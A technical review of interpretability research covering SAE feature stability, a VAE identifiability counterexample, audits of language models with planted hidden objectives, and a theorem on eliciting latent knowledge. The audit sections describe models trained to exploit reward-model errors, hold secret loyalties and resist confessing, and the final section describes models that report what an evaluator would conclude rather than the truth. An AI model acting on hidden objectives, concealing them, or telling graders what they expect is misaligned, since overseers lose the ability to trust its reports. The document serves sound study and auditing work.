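Two encoders can share a dictionary and still represent the same activation with entirely different features. Suppose the dictionary contains four directions in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two, each multiplied by 1, and also of the last two, each multiplied by about 0.75. One encoder can use the first pair and the other the second, and both will reconstruct the activation perfectly with two features. Nelson and colleagues prove a general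 version of this. Their proof builds a special dictionary whose columns all lie in a small subspace, so it shows that the problem can occur but not that it is common.

To exclude such cases they borrow a condition from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. For a small number δ, every relevant combination of features must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

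Decoding must roughly preserve the length of a code. The plane violates this condition because the difference between its two codes has a length of about 1.8 but decodes to zero. Checking every combination in a large dictionary is infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for the features that occur in pairs of actual inputs.

For a fixed dictionary, agreement follows directly from this condition. If two codes both rebuild x to within a distance e, their difference decodes to a vector of length at most 2e, so by the condition the codes differ by at most 2e/√(1 − δ). The full theorem extends this to dictionaries learned independently in separate runs, and needs two more assumptions. The features must occur in varied enough combinations, which rules out two features that always appear together, and their values must vary enough within each combination. While checking the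 proofs with a computer after publication, Nelson and colleagues found that their original version of the last assumption was too weak and replaced it.

How useful the theorem is in practice depends on the size of the reconstruction error. On Pythia-160M, the most accurate SAE had a mean squared error of 0.148 on activations scaled to length 1, so the typical distance between an activation and its reconstruction was 0.38. Even with δ = 0, the simple bound then allows two codes to differ by 0.77, which is most of the length of a code.

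The experiments changed the TopK SAE in three stages. AbsTopK allows negative feature values, so a concept and its opposite can share a direction. iSAE adds a penalty that enforces the length condition. iSAE-ME also replaces the simple encoder with one that refines its output in five steps. The table gives the overlap between runs (features active in both, divided by features active in either), followed by the reconstruction error. DINOv2 is an image model, and the synthetic data come from a planted dictionary of 4,096 clustered directions.

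| Model | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.15 / 0.36 | 0.40 / 0.17 | 0.52 / 0.22 |
| AbsTopK | 0.39 / 0.30 | 0.63 / 0.18 | 0.52 / 0.24 |
| iSAE | 0.50 / 0.32 | 0.53 / 0.18 | 0.59 / 0.24 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.87 / 0.04 | 0.38 / 0.15 | 0.36 / 0.19 |

The changes worked as the theory predicts on synthetic data, where the overlap of iSAE-ME reached 0.997 with randomly scattered directions, but not on real activations. Two TopK runs with an overlap of 0.40 share about 23 of the 40 features active per input. The best overlap on Pythia was 0.63, or about 31 shared features. AbsTopK achieved this without the penalty that the theorem suggests, and adding the penalty lowered the overlap to 0.53. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to reach the best solution.

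In both real networks, the model with the lowest reconstruction error also had the least overlap between runs. This difference was not visible in how useful the models were on later tasks. In a test of how well a few features could predict known concepts on Pythia, all four models scored between 0.906 and 0.909.

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, offer another explanation of the instability. The SAE objective depends only on one layer's activations, not on how the network computes with them, so nothing ties the features to the network's own structure. Dhor and Chen treat the layers as steps in time and fit a linear rule for how quantities evolve from one layer to the next. They prove that, under their assumptions, the eigenvalues of this rule are a property of the model, and that the error in estimating them halves when the number of samples quadruples. This identifiability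 removes one reason to distrust the quantities, but they are still hard to interpret. On a standard test of how a model tracks names in a sentence, the associated directions predicted the effects of interventions better than random directions but worse than PCA did.

### Two VAEs with the same training record

Good reconstruction can guarantee little about whether a decomposition is faithful, although auditors often treat it as a sign of faithfulness. Hayashi's theorem shows this for VAEs whose latents serve as discrete codes, with a construction simple enough to follow by hand.

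In this example, the latent space is a square with a uniform prior, divided into three rows and three columns. The encoder-side rule for writing codes gives a point's row, and the decoder-side rule for reading them gives its column. The data consist of three images. The first VAE encodes image 1 somewhere in row 1, column 1; image 2 in row 2, column 2; and image 3 in row 3, column 3. The second VAE encodes image 1 in row 1, column 2; image 2 in row 2, column 3; and image 3 in row 3, column 1. In both models, the decoder maps each image's cell back to that image and the other six cells to six images that never occur in the data.

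| | First VAE | Second VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction term, every image | 0 (perfect) | 0 (perfect) |
| KL term, every image | ln 9 = 2.20 nats | 2.20 nats |
| ELBO and log probability, every image | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Information about the image in the latents | ln 3 = 1.10 nats | 1.10 nats |
| Use of each code, written or read | One third | One third |
| Images generated from the prior | Nine, equally often | The same nine, equally often |
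| Written and read codes agree | Always | Never |

The encoder's distribution is exactly the true posterior in both models, so better inference would not help. The ELBO rewards a decoder only for undoing its encoder, and a decoder can do that with either arrangement of cells.

Renaming the codes would repair the second VAE, so its failure matters only when the names used by the two rules are fixed. They are fixed in an audit that labels a latent by the inputs that activate it and then uses that label to interpret changes in the output. Hayashi does not claim that trained VAEs often behave like the second model. In five VAEs trained on handwritten digits, the codes agreed for 77% of latents from encoded images but only 53% of latents drawn from the prior. Across 240 other VAEs, changing the pair of rules for the same trained model typically changed the agreement by more than half of its full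 range.

The KL term limits how much agreement can differ between encoded and generated data, but the limit is usually loose. If the term is B nats, the guaranteed interval is at least 1 − e^(−B) wide. At 2.20 nats that is 0.89, so the bound is almost uninformative. Hayashi therefore recommends using the bound only when it is tight enough, and otherwise counting how often agreement occurs in draws from the prior. With 20,000 draws, this gives the agreement to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

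The theorem is about VAEs, but the dictionary in the plane shows a similar problem for SAEs, because completely different sets of active features can give perfect reconstruction. Reconstruction error alone therefore doesn't test the feature labels an audit uses. The audit should also report how often the features recur across runs and whether changing a feature has the effect its label implies.

### A hidden objective and 56 altered models

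Practical audits have so far used latents mainly to generate hypotheses. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an exercise that Anthropic organised in 2025. Researchers trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models (the systems that score answers during training) would rate highly, including exploiting their errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its internals or training data, failed. Because the successful teams had several tools, the outcome does not show how much the SAEs contributed.

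Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how much each tool contributed. They implanted 14 hidden behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, secret geopolitical loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. They trained one model for each combination of behaviour, two implanting methods and two methods of training the model not to confess, making 56 models. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and a run succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

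| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text completion, with another model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| No added tool | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

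None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. The SAE tool ran 50 general prompts, listed the 50 strongest features at each word, and discarded positions where the features had no common theme. It gave little benefit on any type of model. Some other tools that use activations did help on models that learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the five tools that use internals averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone.

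The result does not prove that unstable features were the cause. Fifty general prompts may never trigger a behaviour that appears only in special situations, and then no decomposition of the activations would show it. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that even when a tool surfaced evidence, the agent often failed to benefit from it, because it used the tool too little, could not tell signal from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a hypothesis.

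Neither exercise relied on an identifiability guarantee. Researchers knew the planted behaviour and could check each guess against it, so a feature only had to suggest the right guess. If a feature is misleading, a behavioural test can expose the error. But to conclude that a model has no hidden objective because no feature for one is active, an auditor would need assurance that the SAE would contain such a feature and that the feature would be active when the objective is.

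### The VAE as a comparison point for activations

The VAE has three advantages as a baseline for new methods of decomposing activations. Researchers have documented its failures for a decade, so they know what to look for. Unlike most SAE features, it has scores on shared benchmarks with known factors. Some identifiable models, such as the iVAE, reduce to a VAE without their extra information, so comparing the two isolates the effect of an assumption.

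That last advantage mostly disappears on activations. An iSAE without its additions is a TopK SAE, which makes the TopK SAE a closer control than a VAE. A VAE may also have too few usable latents. In the linear case, its active latents have orthogonal effects, so a 768-dimensional space has room for at most 768 of them. If superposition is real and a layer holds thousands of features, a VAE has to omit or mix most of them, however many latents it starts with. Its Gaussian prior also suits quantities that always vary, such as head angle, better than features that are absent from most inputs.

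The benchmark results for VAEs come from raw images, and a simpler method, a plain autoencoder with ICA, matches or beats them on much of that record. Outperforming only a VAE on activations would therefore be weak evidence for a new method. The VAE is more useful as one of several controls, especially for a method whose theory concerns a small number of dense factors.

Nelson and colleagues compare SAEs only with other SAEs, and Sheshadri and colleagues compare auditing tools. Neither group compares a VAE with an identifiable method on a language model's activations, and perhaps nobody has published such a comparison.

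### Steps of a fair comparison

A comparison of this kind could proceed as follows:

1. Plant the factors. Generate synthetic activations from a known dictionary, as Nelson and colleagues did, and also collect real activations on texts that vary in known ways, such as language, tense and topic. Include some factors that are correlated, because independent factors favour ICA and the VAE.
2. Give every method the same activations from the same layer, and the same amount of tuning. Equal capacity is harder to define. A VAE with 4,096 latents may use a few hundred for every input, while an SAE uses 40 that change from input to input. Researchers should train each method at several sizes and compare models with similar reconstruction error, reporting both the total number of latents and the number in use.
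3. Train many copies. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, ten runs per method give a standard error of 0.045 for the difference between two averages, too large to detect a real difference of 0.05. Fifty runs reduce it to 0.02. All the runs belong in the result, including the bad ones.
4. Choose settings without labels, by a rule fixed in advance, such as agreement between runs among models below a set reconstruction error. An auditor of a real model would have no labels for its hidden factors either.
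5. Only then use the planted factors to score the chosen models. A measure of whether each latent follows a single factor should stand next to one of how much information the latents hold together, since a single score can hide mixing. Agreement between runs needs its own column.
6. Change individual latents and check that the model's output changes as their labels imply.

The same scores for a few simple controls show what a good result means:

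| Control | What it would mean if it did as well as the new method |
|---|---|
| ICA or PCA on the same activations | The gain comes from choosing better axes, not from the new assumption |
| The new method without its key assumption | The assumption contributes nothing on these data |
| Random features of the same number | The score reflects chance matches |
| A linear probe (a weighted sum of the activations, fitted with labels) | The new method has found these factors about as accurately as labels would |

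Random features matter most when labels are few. With 10,000 labelled activations, Joshi and colleagues' approximation puts the best chance match among 4,096 features at only about 0.04. If even a probe cannot find a planted factor, the layer may not encode it linearly, in which case a linear decomposition could not be expected to find it either.

### Recovering a latent and obtaining an honest answer

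*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on training a model to report its knowledge, which an auditor might try instead of examining its latents. The paper uses "latent" in a different sense, for any fact that the person asking cannot observe, wherever the model stores it. It calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the model's beliefs.

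In one example, developers train a model to say whether computer code is correct, and a human engineer grades its answers. If the engineer grades every training example correctly, two policies get a perfect score: an honest one that reports the model's own assessment of the code, and an "evaluation simulator" that reports what the engineer would conclude. Their answers differ only when the code has errors too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is when honesty matters most.

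The main theorem covers training strategies that depend only on behaviour and have no preference among models that perform optimally in training. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, such a strategy may produce the simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, the strategy is certain to produce the simulator. Suppose the engineer predictably approves 5% of the programs by mistake. An honest model that spots these errors scores 95% and the simulator scores 100%, so every optimal model is a simulator.

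The proof resembles that of the impossibility theorem for disentanglement, since in both cases two solutions fit the training data equally well. The result might be avoided in similar ways. The proof assumes that training is indifferent between the solutions, but training may favour honest models, although nobody has shown that it does. Developers could also give feedback based on the model's internals, which the theorem does not cover, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability for this. They also assume that people and the model describe the world with the same variables, so they do not address the possibility that the model's concepts have no human equivalent.

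Recovering a model's latents is a separate problem from getting it to report honestly. A model could have a perfectly identified latent for "this code contains an error" and still answer that the code is fine. It is also possible for a model with fully entangled latents to answer every question honestly.

Reading the latent directly would avoid the need for an honest answer, but the auditor has to find the right one. The simulator must represent what the engineer will conclude, and may also represent whether the code works. If the engineer was right about all 1,000 labelled programs, both latents match the labels perfectly, so an SAE trained on those data could merge them. Adding programs with subtle errors would let the latents vary separately, and an unsupervised method could use these programs without anyone knowing which ones are faulty. To tell which latent represents the truth, though,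 the auditor needs at least one program that the engineer would misjudge and whose correctness is known from another source.
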